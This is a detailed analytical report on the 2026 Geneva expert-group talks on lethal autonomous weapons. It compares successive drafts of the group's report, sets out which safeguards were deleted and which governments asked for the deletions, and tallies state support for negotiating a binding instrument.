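Excluding observers still has a considerable drawback, because they can improve a text and the parties lose their advice just as the wording becomes final. In Wednesday's public session, for example, Mexico thanked the ICRC for its contribution on how to test these weapons and accepted "representativeness", a term that the discussion had produced. The ICRC could still speak to diplomats in the corridor on Friday night, but it could not respond from the floor to a proposed deletion, because the session was reserved for the parties.

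Closing the talks also removes a check on governments. A delegation that wants a safeguard removed no longer has to explain why in public, and it can later describe the result as a collective compromise. Governments that gave way escape scrutiny too, because their voters cannot tell how long they defended the safeguard.

Closing the talks also makes the report harder for lawyers to interpret later. If two governments disagree in 2030 about what a sentence in it means, they will want to know which alternatives the group rejected and why. The chair and Türkiye evidently understood this, because both went back on the record with their interpretations before the final session.

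The group could have kept its talks private and still left a better record. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, published a summary of the discussions after the March session, but UNODA's page lists none for the September session. The group could have published a list of the late proposals after the adoption, naming the country behind each one. Delegates could still have bargained in private that night, and the public would have learned which governments had asked for the deletions.

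## The drafts compared: what was removed, when, and what it would have required

According to the United Nations transcript of the opening meeting, in den Bosch's draft report of 7 July took over the rolling text of 5 June. On 11 August he circulated suggested changes, and delegates worked from those until he issued his revised draft on Thursday 3 September.

The wording compared here comes from the December 2025 rolling text and, for later versions, from what the chair, delegates and observers quoted or described. Most of those quotations come from the machine-generated transcripts, so their wording is approximate. Paragraph numbers changed as the chair added, split and deleted text. The clause on predictability, for example, was 39(c) in July, 40(c) in the August suggestions and 39(c) again in the revised draft.

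| Provision | July draft | Revised draft, 3 September | Adopted report | When it changed | Known requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability and reliability | Targeting functions "adequately predictable and reliable" | "Adequately" reliable; predictable, with no qualifier | Absent | After Thursday afternoon | US, Israel: delete the clause. Russia: define the terms |
| Traceability | Included | Included | Absent | After Thursday afternoon | US, Israel: delete. India, Russia: reservations |
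| Explainability | Included | Absent | Absent | Thursday morning | Israel: delete. India, Russia, UAE: reservations |
| Human assessment of legality, the likeliest source of the reported "target check" | Included, under a responsible chain of command | Probably kept in its own sub-paragraph | Unclear; not among the losses Human Rights Watch listed | Unclear | None known |
| Ethical considerations | Included beside legal obligations | Probably kept in the same sub-paragraph | Absent | Probably after Thursday morning | None known by country |
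| Design and development | States should take the elements into account when designing, developing and using weapons | Kept, reworded | Absent | After Thursday morning | Russia, US, Israel: delete |
| Reach of the law | "Applicable international law, in particular IHL" | "Applicable international law" still in the paragraph on legal reviews | IHL only | At least partly after Thursday afternoon | Israel: refer only to IHL |
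| Manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer | States "shall refrain", if a weapon cannot comply with IHL | Absent | Absent | Thursday morning, by the chair | Türkiye, Russia, Israel: delete |

### The predictability clause, draft by draft

The clause removed in September had also been absent from the December text, which contained none of the four words whose loss campaigners later lamented. In that version, the GGE on LAWS asked states to ensure, through testing and training, that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations. When in den Bosch presented it to observers in January, Acheson reported, a few of them noted that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing.

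The requirement was back by the summer. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes paragraph 39(c) of the July draft as requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate. The functions that identify, select and engage targets had to be "adequately" predictable and reliable.

In August the chair suggested a stricter version that removed "adequately", which some delegations had found ambiguous, and covered the weapon's effects as well as its operation. Under the new clause, put together from the amendments that France and Israel read out, states were to ensure that the targeting functions worked predictably and reliably, and that the weapon's functioning and effects were predictable, explainable and traceable.

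Delegates debated this version on Wednesday 2 September, and according to the UN transcript, many of the critics wanted to soften it rather than delete it. Türkiye called absolute predictability unrealistic for systems that learn and asked to restore "adequately". France wanted the same word and added that a full explanation of a machine-learning system might be neither possible nor necessary. India could work with "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about the other two terms. Israel offered to keep the first half of the clause with "sufficiently" and drop the second half. South Korea suggested a separate paragraph that would only encourage states to pursue these qualities.

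Russia objected that nobody had explained what the terms meant or how states would apply them, and said it was ready to help define them. The United States had serious concerns about the clause, but proposed its own text, under which states would test the "reliability" of the weapons. In den Bosch, who knew that some delegations wanted the clause removed, asked them to discuss the concepts and look for a compromise.

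His revised draft the next morning attempted one. It left out explainability and put "adequately" back in front of "reliable". It also moved "predictable" to the second half of the sentence, where it had no qualifier, so Türkiye asked for one there too.

On Thursday afternoon, the US delegate said he preferred to delete 39(c), according to the United Nations transcript, but was still willing to work with the concepts if others were prepared to spend considerably more time on them. Israel supported deletion and singled out the word "traceable". Pakistan, Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru all defended the clause, and most of them offered to adjust its language. Pakistan said it was not seeking absolute predictability. Six more delegations were waiting to speak when the chair stopped the discussion and set the clause aside.

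According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted report contains none of the four terms. Explainability had been dropped on Thursday morning, so only the other three can have been removed in the closed talks that followed. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) includes a request that states keep all four, but Bonnie Docherty delivered that statement on Tuesday 1 September, so it concerned the earlier text.

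It is unclear from the public debate why no softened version of the clause survived. A clause on "adequate" predictability and reliability would have met the stated concerns of Türkiye, France and India, and most of those Israel raised on Wednesday. One plausible explanation is a lack of time. A compromise needed definitions, a qualifier and a link to existing law that every party could accept by Friday night, whereas a deletion needed no drafting. Another is that supporters gave the clause up in return for something they valued more, such as the word "control".

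### What the four words asked of developers and commanders

On Thursday a representative of Nottingham University, attending as an observer, offered definitions of the kind Russia had asked for. The definitions of predictability and reliability were close to the words' ordinary meanings. Explainability meant being able to understand a weapon's behaviour under foreseeable conditions, and traceability meant recording and keeping enough data to reconstruct what it had done.

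Suppose a company is developing a drone that hunts tanks. To meet the clause, it would test the drone in fog and snow and among burnt-out vehicles, measure how often it picked the right target, and tell the buyer in which conditions its behaviour was no longer foreseeable. The drone would log what its sensors detected and what its software did with the data. If it hit a tractor, engineers should be able to find out why the software had classified the tractor as a tank. A commander would have to keep the drone out of conditions in which nobody had established how it behaves.

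Pakistan made the most complete case for the clause. Under the draft, people were to judge from a weapon's anticipated effects whether an attack would be lawful, which they can do only if the weapon behaves predictably and consistently. Other paragraphs called for individual accountability and for investigations of possible violations. Pakistan argued that neither is possible after a strike unless the designers have already made the system traceable and explainable.

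The best argument against the clause is that attackers already have to limit the effects of their attacks. If predictability follows from that duty, the clause repeats the law in less precise words, and if the clause goes further, it changes the law implicitly. Israel made the second point in the debate on a related prohibition, arguing that the law requires reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm from the information available, and that surprises on the battlefield do not make an attack unlawful. The word "adequately" would have met much of this objection, but it would have left each state to decide what was adequate.

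The objection is much weaker for traceability and explainability. Both would have helped investigators after an attack, and the general rules on attacks do not specify what data a developer should record. India was right that neither is an IHL term, but the clause used "should", so it recommended them without creating an obligation. Of the four, traceability would probably have been the most useful to restore, because it is a concrete measure that engineers know how to build and the rest of the text did not include it.

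### The reported check on targets and the reference to ethics

No known draft contains the exact human check on AI-identified targets that the Post says negotiators removed. The closest wording is in the December text, where a measure on the chain of command called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", particularly concerning the effects of the targeting functions, and for "due regard for ethical considerations". In her statement of 1 September, Docherty described paragraph 36 of the July draft in similar terms. Two of the three deletions the Post reported may therefore come from a single sentence.

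The December wording did not require anyone to approve each target. If a commander wanted to send drones into a valley for two hours to attack armoured vehicles, a person would have had to assess whether the drones' way of finding and choosing targets was lawful there, given the farm traffic on the roads. Nobody would have had to look at each vehicle on a screen before the drone fired.

The best argument that this added something is that it specified a task for a person to do. A general statement that IHL applies does not specify who must consider legality, or what they must consider. The opposing argument is that a machine has no legal duties, so the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution already fall on people, and a commander would have had to make the same assessment anyway.

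The chair appears to have kept the sentence in his revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript of Thursday morning, some delegations had told him that the point of one sub-paragraph was at its beginning. He made that beginning a separate sub-paragraph and moved the rest into a new one, which he kept because many delegations considered it essential. The beginning was probably the measure on the chain of command, and the rest covered the legal assessment and ethics. The split also made the rest easier to delete, since negotiators could now remove it without changing the text on the chain of command.

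A small piece of evidence suggests that negotiators had not deleted the whole sub-paragraph containing the words on ethics by Friday afternoon. On Thursday, the measure on changes to a weapon's mission appears to have been sub-paragraph (d). Türkiye's delegate still called it (d) in Friday's public session, according to the United Nations transcript, although the number of the whole paragraph had dropped by one. If an entire earlier sub-paragraph had been deleted, the letter should have changed too. Negotiators may have cut only the words on ethics, or removed more that night.

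The Post's sources were most likely describing a cut to the sentence on legal assessment. The available evidence does not support the claim that the group deleted a rule requiring human approval of every strike.

The removal of the reference to ethics is better established, since both the Post and Human Rights Watch reported it. The reference mattered most where an attack would be lawful but still troubling. Fleeing soldiers who have not surrendered, for instance, are generally lawful targets. A commander who had to give due regard to ethics would at least have had to ask whether to let a machine kill them. Supporters of the reference could also point out that the talks began partly because of ethical objections to machines making such decisions.

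On the other hand, "due regard" sets no checkable standard, and governments disagree about what ethics demands. The December text also contained an older formula that partly overlaps with the "due regard" wording, keeping civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies. No one objected to the corresponding paragraph on Thursday.

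No government is on record in Wednesday's or Thursday's public debate as asking to delete the ethics reference. The chair had reserved the paragraphs on the role of humans for closed consultations on both evenings. The attribution of this deletion to the United States and Russia depends entirely on the Post's sources and Human Rights Watch.

### The chair's deletion of former paragraph 34

On Thursday morning In den Bosch himself cut a different paragraph from the one that referred to design and development, so his deletion does not explain the reported loss of those references.

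The December version of former paragraph 34 said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. A second sentence let states keep a minimum quantity for training and developing countermeasures. Acheson reported that some observers attacked this exception as a loophole in January. It was no longer in the text that delegates discussed in September. Its removal created new opponents. South Korea said the paragraph could not work without an exception for research, training and countermeasures, and India also missed the balance that the second sentence had provided.

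The paragraph would have applied to companies and ministries long before any battle. If tests showed that a swarm could not distinguish soldiers from civilians, the state would have had to stop producing it and refuse to export it, even if it never meant to use the swarm itself. A rule that covers only use lets states stockpile such weapons, which someone may later sell, steal or fire.

Türkiye, Russia and Israel asked for the whole paragraph to be deleted. Türkiye argued that IHL governs the use of weapons, and that bans on producing them exist only where states have negotiated a treaty for that purpose, as they did for chemical weapons and cluster munitions. Russia objected that a state conducting a proper legal review would never produce an unlawful weapon. This is true of a state that reviews its weapons honestly and acts on the result, but the paragraph would have mattered for states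 that do not.

The chair explained that "shall" was unacceptable to some delegations because it implied treaty language, while "should" risked "watering down existing obligations". He added that the subject might return in future negotiations. The objection to "should" holds only if states already have a duty not to make such weapons, and Türkiye denied that any such general duty exists. The deletion let the group avoid settling that question, which is probably why so many governments that disliked the deletion were willing to accept it.

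At least ten states expressed regret over the deletion that day, including Austria, Brazil, Belgium, Cuba and New Zealand. Germany put on record that it still considered the subject an integral part of future negotiations. The United States discussed more than a dozen paragraphs in its Wednesday statement but did not mention this one.

### Design and development

In July, paragraph 37 said that states should take the whole list of elements into account when they design, develop and use autonomous weapons. In August the chair moved it to the end of the text to make clear that it covered everything before it. It was still there on Thursday morning, as paragraph 47, and he said then that he had adjusted the wording to clarify what it did and did not cover.

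Another element, which called for people to be able to deactivate a weapon in time, illustrates the paragraph's purpose. A commander can deactivate a weapon only if its engineers gave it a radio link, a timer or some other way to stop it. A company that reads the requirement at the start can plan for the extra weight, cost and battery power, rather than learning of it after production has begun and possibly having to redesign the weapon. Brazil supported the paragraph, arguing that taking the elements into account would help keep development in line with IHL.

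Russia, the United States and Israel each asked the group to delete the provision. Russia thought it overlapped with the paragraph on legal reviews, which already covered development. The United States said it was unclear what states were supposed to do, and that "should be taken into account" weakened the elements that restated binding law. Israel objected that the list mixed legal obligations with recommended practices, and that one general clause would blur the distinction between them.

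The American point about dilution is sound, since nobody should merely "take into account" a prohibition. But the group could have fixed the problem by adding a statement that the paragraph did not affect existing obligations. Russia's point is less convincing. A legal review determines whether the use of a weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, and a weapon can pass that test and still lack features that would make it easier to control.

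On Thursday the elements ran to paragraph 47, but on Friday Türkiye's delegate placed the report's recommendations, which follow the elements, in paragraph 46. This suggests that at least one paragraph after the legal reviews had been removed by then, in addition to the one that had probably been removed from before them. The most likely candidate is the paragraph on design and development, which was the last element and which three governments had asked to delete.

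If that is correct, the group lost both paragraphs within about a day and a half. On Wednesday India had said that the group might not need former paragraph 34 because the paragraph on design and development already addressed much of the same concern.

### From international law to humanitarian law

The July draft called for the use of autonomous weapons to comply with "applicable international law, in particular IHL". That wording also covered other bodies of law, above all human rights law. According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted report refers only to IHL.

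The difference shows when soldiers do police work. An army occupying a town might put an autonomous gun at a checkpoint. If enemy fighters attack, IHL governs the response. If a smuggler tries to run the checkpoint, human rights law may govern instead. The ICRC's working paper describes the human rights test as much stricter, allowing force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The July wording would have required the officer in charge to control the gun in a way that satisfied both bodies of law.

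The best argument for the narrower wording is that the convention regulates weapons in armed conflict, and leaving out human rights law does not repeal it, so the officer at the checkpoint has the same duties as before. The best argument for the wider wording is that if a future protocol requires human control only to the extent needed to comply with IHL, its members could meet that requirement with a weapon that nobody could lawfully use for policing.

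Israel is the only government on record in the Wednesday and Thursday debates as asking for this change throughout the text. It wanted consistency and no "broader legal standard". France was concerned about only one paragraph. It said the duty to "prevent and suppress" violations comes from IHL, whereas other branches of law express states' duties differently. France therefore proposed a separate sentence for each, which would have made the text more exact without narrowing it.

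The narrowing probably happened in stages. On Thursday morning the chair had already aligned one of the affected paragraphs with the convention's preamble. But that afternoon India and Panama read the phrase "applicable international law" aloud from the paragraph on legal reviews, so at least part of the narrowing came later.

### Which governments asked for the cuts

The public debate supports the claim that the United States and Russia sought many of these changes, but it also shows that other countries sought some of them. Israel asked to delete the predictability clause, the paragraph on design and development and former paragraph 34, and wanted the references to international law narrowed. Those requests cover more of the reported losses than either country in the Post's headline had publicly asked for by Thursday afternoon. Türkiye pressed for one of the deletions, and India shared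 several of the doubts.

The record establishes only that at least three governments had asked for some of the cuts before the final talks began. A public request on Thursday does not prove who insisted on the deletion on Friday night. A government may drop a demand when others resist, and under the consensus rule the last government still refusing determines the result. Israel, for example, may have given way early while the United States or Russia held out.

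It also contains evidence against a joint American and Russian plan. The chair's revised draft had removed the statement in paragraph 27 that IHL applies "regardless of the technology used". The United States had objected that some rules, such as those on mines and incendiary weapons, do depend on technology. Russia asked for the phrase to be restored. Its delegate said he was hearing the American objection for the first time, asked for an explanation and proposed that the two delegations talk informally. The two countries may have cooperated on other paragraphs, or later that night, but they had evidently not agreed on a common text.

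At least one American deletion, if anything, strengthened the draft. The chair had added "as feasible" to the paragraphs on preventing bias in the software and on automation bias, the human tendency to trust a machine too readily. The United Kingdom, Switzerland and Belgium worried that the phrase gave states too much leeway. The United States proposed deleting it without restoring the older "as much as possible". The United Kingdom agreed, and the chair removed it immediately.

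By the July draft, before the September session, the rolling text had lost an important protection. The ICRC notes that earlier versions restricted autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. A civilian bus carrying troops in the morning is a lawful target then, but it may be carrying schoolchildren by the afternoon, and a drone launched at noon may not detect the change.

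The ICRC asked states to restore it and to add a prohibition on weapons designed or used to target people. It found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using such weapons against people would not pose a significant risk of violating IHL, whether the people were civilians or soldiers who were wounded, sick or surrendering. Neither proposal was in the July draft, so neither was removed on the last night. But limiting targets to tanks and warships might have protected civilians more than the word "predictable".

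### What the adopted report kept

The ICRC's paper also listed four parts of the July draft as essential: the characterisation in paragraph 25, the prohibitions, the detailed measures on human judgement and control, and the requirements for a weapon's whole life cycle, such as testing. Some of each remained in the adopted report, though how much varied.

The adopted text keeps the characterisation, with one late change. The revised draft had referred to engaging a target "with force", and Greece regretted the loss of "lethal". The adopted version again requires a lethal effect. Read alone, that requirement could exclude many weapons that usually destroy equipment. However, the chair's recorded understanding is that a weapon's capability is what matters, and he applied this to the manner of engagement as well, so most of these weapons would still be covered.

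On that reading, a drone that could kill a radar's crew is covered even when its user sends it against an unmanned radar. An air-defence gun built to shoot down missiles also seems to be covered if it can kill the pilot of an aircraft. A device that can only throw a net over small drones would not be covered. No delegate challenged the chair's explanation when he invited comments in the formal session. However, the explanation is not part of paragraph 25, and sub-paragraph (c) leaves states free to reach a different understanding later.

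The reference to human judgement and control may be the most significant language that was kept. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that in March the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted report still affirms that control and judgement are needed to comply with the law, so the United States did not get everything it wanted in the closed talks.

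The wording is weaker than supporters had wanted. Human Rights Watch had asked for "human" to apply to both "control" and "judgment". The Nottingham representative pointed out that "human" no longer stood before "control" in the revised draft, and on Friday Türkiye quoted the phrase as "control and human judgment". A reader could argue that a machine might then exercise control, although Stop Killer Robots noted that Thursday's text elsewhere recognises that human beings do so. Sri Lanka and Stop Killer Robots also objected to the words "as feasible" in the paragraph on how people exercise judgement. Those words might let an army in a fast-moving battle claim that proper consideration had not been feasible.

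At least one of the practical measures, the limit on a weapon changing its own mission, was still in place on Friday afternoon. Türkiye accepted it on the understanding that a weapon may still act on its own within parameters a person has authorised in advance, including to navigate and protect itself. For example, a drone could change its route to escape jamming but could not switch to a new class of target.

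The report also keeps restrictions on systems that cannot comply with IHL, but their wording seems to have changed. On Thursday Russia asked to replace "it is prohibited" with "must not be used", and Norway, Switzerland, Cuba, Austria, Panama and Peru resisted. On Friday Türkiye listed paragraphs 31 and 32 among those with "must", which suggests that Russia got the change. Norway had said that the two wordings mean more or less the same, so the main loss was a clear signal that the future instrument should contain prohibitions.

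It is less certain what became of the separate prohibition on weapons whose effects their users cannot anticipate and limit. The United States considered it redundant, and Israel wanted to delete "anticipated". The prohibition covered much of what the predictability clause required, so if it survived intact, removing "predictable" changed comparatively little. If it did not, the adopted text does not plainly state that users must be able to foresee what a weapon will do.

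The provision on legal reviews stayed in the draft, as paragraph 37 by Friday, and held each state only to its own obligations. Governments argued until late over whether the reviews should extend to modifications. A software update can turn a weapon that recognises tanks into one that also attacks lorries, so a review of the original version may be of little use in judging the new one. Russia wanted the provision on modifications deleted. The United States rejected the chair's wording but had offered its own, which recommended a review when a change could make the weapon unlawful or substantially alter the circumstances in which its use was lawful. Brazil called the subject "absolutely central" and was ready to work from the American text.

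The principle that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine had wide support, and nobody objected to the paragraph on individual accountability when the chair called it on Thursday. Russia, however, regarded the duty to investigate incidents as interference in states' internal affairs. Pakistan replied that the draft called only for "internal" mechanisms and prescribed no particular body or procedure. In den Bosch cut the investigation paragraph to what he called its essence. An army would still be expected to investigate a strike that went wrong, but without the traceability clause, the report does not call for the weapon's makers to keep the data that investigators would need.

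## What governments said, and how many supported the text

Delegates gave public reasons for most of the changes they wanted, some on 2 and 3 September and others the following week, when the preparatory committee for the Review Conference discussed the adopted report. A government's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but readers can still check them against what its delegates asked for.

### The American case

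When delegations first reacted to the revised draft on Thursday 3 September, Switzerland proposed three tests for it: the text should be legally sound, keep both tiers of prohibitions and regulations, and give the next stage of work a solid enough basis. The US delegate adopted the same tests and said the draft already did well on the last two. He called the remaining work, on how the draft described the law, "really a technical exercise", according to the United Nations transcript. The group had to state legal rules accurately and make clear where the text was recommending something else.

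The problem he described is real, because the states at the talks have not all joined the same treaties. The draft's paragraph on legal reviews borrowed a phrase from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Most states have joined that treaty, but the United States, Türkiye, India and Israel have not. Stating that every state "must" conduct such reviews could imply that these four had a duty they never accepted. The US delegate therefore proposed deleting "must" and referring only to each state's own obligations. In the paragraph on internal mechanisms for dealing with incidents, he suggested "need to" because he did not think the law already required such mechanisms. The United Kingdom and South Korea agreed, Panama wanted to keep "must", and Russia insisted on "are encouraged to".

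Some American requests were as technical as he said, such as one that would only have changed "which" to "that", but others went much further. According to the United Nations transcript of Thursday afternoon, the delegate could not accept the provision on reviewing modified weapons and preferred to delete the clause on predictability. He also announced significant edits to two of the prohibitions, which the chair described as "rather drastic changes".

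The US delegate objected to the predictability clause even though it used "should", which made it a recommendation and not law. He said the measures in this part of the text lacked a "clear nexus" to their purpose, which he took to be compliance with IHL. Pakistan, Ireland and Switzerland were willing to add such a link, but the Swiss delegate argued that a paragraph with "should" could also recommend measures that were useful for other reasons. Legal drafting could not settle the disagreement between the United States and Switzerland, which was about the purpose of the text. The United States wanted it to explain how to obey existing law, while Switzerland thought it could also set out good practice.

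The following week the US delegate called the report a collective success and praised its characterisation and its paragraphs on control and human judgement. He said the group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply and when states should review modified weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, he wanted a mandate of several years, with more sessions, legal and technical subgroups, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. This request makes it unlikely that the US wanted to end the talks, though it would also suit a government that wanted to put off binding rules.

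### American policy at home

The Pentagon's policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it reissued in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and calls for realistic testing. It also applies the department's ethical principles for AI, which include reliability and traceability, two words in the clause that the United States asked to delete in Geneva.

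That is not strictly a contradiction, because the Pentagon can rewrite a directive on its own but would need other governments' agreement to rewrite an international text. Still, the directive makes it harder to argue that the words are too vague to apply, since American weapons programmes already work with them.

US domestic policy was also changing. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a January 2026 Pentagon memo on speeding up the adoption of AI "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. On 27 February the Pentagon broke with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let it use Anthropic's products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI then signed a contract that allowed "any lawful use". This standard resembles the American position in Geneva, because in both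 cases the government accepts only the law as a limit.

President Trump ordered an update to the directive in June 2026, which suggests that the 2023 version was still formally in force. The Pentagon had published no replacement when the Geneva talks ended.

The diplomat who told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over six months was describing a change since about March 2026. An earlier sign came in November 2025, in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted against a general resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. Only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it. The US delegation warned of a "global governance regime" that would centralise control over a critical technology.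 A longer quotation in Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* shows that the delegation also feared such control over "the United States of America's warfighters". The same objection would apply to an international text on how armies should control autonomous weapons, although the resolution was not specifically about them.

### Russia's case

Russia gave its fullest argument at the preparatory committee. Its delegate said that existing international law, including IHL, applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions. He also said that autonomous weapons had large advantages and could significantly reduce the harm that IHL is meant to limit. Russia agreed that human control is important for complying with the law, but said that each state should decide what form that control takes.

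If each state may choose its own form of human control, there is very little to check. One army might require an officer to approve a search area and a time limit before each launch, while another might count the choice of target types at the factory as human control. Both could claim to have met the requirement, and neither would have a standard by which to criticise the other.

The claim about reducing harm is plausible for some weapons. A machine does not fire out of fear or exhaustion, and it may aim more accurately than a soldier under attack. But the benefit depends on the weapon reliably recognising its targets, so a government that makes this argument has a reason to want the predictability clause.

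Russia is a party to Additional Protocol I, so it could not easily rely on the American point that states have different treaty obligations. On Thursday it mostly objected to wording that directed what states do internally. It wanted "are encouraged to" in two paragraphs on national measures, and asked to remove a reference to "rules of engagement", a term its armed forces do not use.

Russia also wanted one of the prohibitions to include language the group had agreed on in 2019. Under that language, states should consider certain risks when they design, develop, test and deploy these weapons, including civilian casualties, unintended attacks, loss of control and acquisition by terrorists. South Korea suggested using it instead to replace the paragraph on design and development, which Russia wanted to delete. This would have kept design and development in the report, but the group evidently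 did not adopt the compromise, since Human Rights Watch lists both among the losses.

### Türkiye, India, Israel and China

Türkiye stated its reservations more fully than either the United States or Russia. Besides limiting the legal effect of "must", its statement before the final closed session placed several understandings on record, according to the United Nations transcript:

- the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL;
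- they do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use;
- the report does not restrict legitimate research, development or industrial activity;
- it does not require anyone to share source code, training data or other proprietary technology.

The delegate also repeated Türkiye's consistent position that the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument, or the basis for one. The chair agreed to publish the statement on the convention's website. A country can therefore join the consensus on a list of elements while opposing the use most supporters intend for it.

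Le Poidevin listed India, Russia and Türkiye among the countries that shared the American position, but India's own statements were milder. On Thursday its delegate called the revised draft "very promising" but wanted more work on the measures for human control and for reducing risk. India could support Russia's proposal to replace "prohibited" with "must not be used", though it was flexible, and it backed "are encouraged to" in the paragraph on responsibility. It also wanted to add a measure against the diversion, theft or illicit acquisition of these weapons. After the adoption India asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technologies, but it did not rule out an instrument.

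Israel had backed the American proposal to delete the predictability clause, but after the adoption it said little about the report's contents. Its delegate stressed that the report did not prejudge the nature of any later outcome. China's position is the least clear. On Thursday its delegate said that China had made concessions and that some of its concerns about specific paragraphs remained unanswered, but he did not name the paragraphs. The following week China welcomed the report and supported developing rules within the convention through consensus-based negotiations.

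### First reactions to the revised draft

Thirty-eight governments gave general reactions on Thursday, and none rejected the draft as a whole. About a dozen said they could accept it as it stood. South Korea's delegate said the group was "actually there" rather than almost there. France said it could live with the text, and Canada, Denmark, Finland and Bulgaria said they could accept it. Germany's ambassador said nothing kept his country from joining consensus. Ukraine, which was fighting a war with heavy drone use on both sides, promised not to insist on any amendments beyond minor editing.

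Other supporters were less comfortable with the text. Switzerland saw a "possible landing zone" but called the text the minimum it needed, and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. Brazil also spoke of a landing zone and called any wholesale deletion "untenable". Austria considered the draft a minimum basis. Belgium called it far from perfect and said it could only be built up from there. Norway described the landing zone as "razor-thin" and warned that agreement would be hard to reach if the text became any weaker.

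The group then weakened the text, and all five governments joined the consensus. Either their warnings had been negotiating positions, or they decided that night that a weaker report was better than none.

Le Poidevin said that a majority of the countries at the meeting backed the draft. Thursday's speeches support this only for the countries that spoke. Thirty-eight governments are fewer than a third of the convention's 128 parties. Automated Decision Research, which monitors states' positions on autonomous weapons, found that 53 states had made national statements in the formal meetings by Friday morning. Many of the others had spoken only through groups, or not at all.

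### How many states wanted to negotiate

The best-known counts record how many states were ready to negotiate an instrument on the basis of the group's text, not how many approved the September draft. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) names the first 42, of which 39 were parties and three, Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand, were observers. The list included France, Germany and Pakistan, but not the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Türkiye or the United Kingdom. The British advocacy group Article 36 criticised the UK's silence in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. In November 2025 Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria brought the total to 46, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025).

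The largest increase came in March 2026, when 26 more countries declared their support, bringing the total to 72. Many of them may have done so through a group statement by the African parties. In August, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 66 parties among the supporters, just over half of all parties. Four more states declared their support in September.

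| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42, including 39 parties | Negotiating on the basis of the rolling text |
| November 2025 | 46 | The same |
| March 2026 | 72 | The same |
| 4 September 2026 | 76, including 70 parties | Negotiating on the basis of the text as it stood up to 31 August |
| September 2026, cumulative | 130 | A binding instrument in general |
| November 2026 | 98 | A binding instrument, as counted midway through the Review Conference |

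A majority of the convention's parties, 70 of 128 (about 55%), wanted to negotiate on this text. The count comes from a research project that works with the Stop Killer Robots campaign, but it is based on public statements that others can check. It includes states whose regional group made the statement, even if their own delegates never spoke. Some of the 76 had not said that the instrument should be legally binding. The count covers versions of the text up to 31 August, so it does not show how many states supported Thursday's revised draft or the report that the group adopted.

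The figure of 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The gap between it and Automated Decision Research's 130 is probably due to a difference in what they measure, rather than a fall in support. The 130 includes every state that has expressed support since Automated Decision Research began monitoring, whether or not it belongs to the convention. The 98 are probably the states that expressed support at or around the conference. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) also reported that a majority at the conference favoured a binding agreement.

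Votes in the UN General Assembly produce larger totals. In 2023 the First Committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it, and China, Israel and Türkiye abstained, according to the United Nations press summary. The United States did neither. In 2024 the committee's vote was 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024).

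In 2025 the committee voted 156 to 5 for the resolution, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full Assembly then adopted it by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). For autumn 2026, the campaign reported 163 states in support in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

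These votes show wide concern about the weapons, but they are weak evidence of support for the Geneva text. All 193 UN members may vote, including dozens that have not joined the convention. The 2025 resolution called on the expert group to complete its elements with a view to future negotiations, and a government could vote for that without accepting any of the draft.

### Support for particular clauses

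The count of 76 supporters cannot show how many states wanted the predictability clause, because a state can support negotiating on a text without wanting every clause in it. The rolling text of December 2025 lacked the clause and contained none of the four terms that campaigners later missed, yet 26 more countries declared in March that the text was good enough for negotiations. The clause was back by July, and four more countries joined them in September.

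The public debates give more direct evidence. The table lists positions that governments took on 2 and 3 September. It is incomplete because some governments spoke only in closed consultations and others had no chance to speak.

| Provision | Wanted to keep it | Wanted changes | Rejected it or asked to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability and related terms | Mexico, Ukraine, Peru, Spain, Panama, Pakistan, Ireland, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium | Australia, Singapore, UK, Japan, France, Türkiye, India, South Korea, Russia | US, Israel |
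| Reviews of modified weapons | Mexico, Ukraine, Peru, Spain, Panama, Mozambique, Brazil | UK | Russia, US |
| Design and development | Brazil, Pakistan, Austria, Mexico, Peru, Mozambique | South Korea | Russia, US, Israel |
| Prohibition of weapons with effects that users cannot anticipate or limit | Panama, Peru | US, Russia, India, Israel | None |
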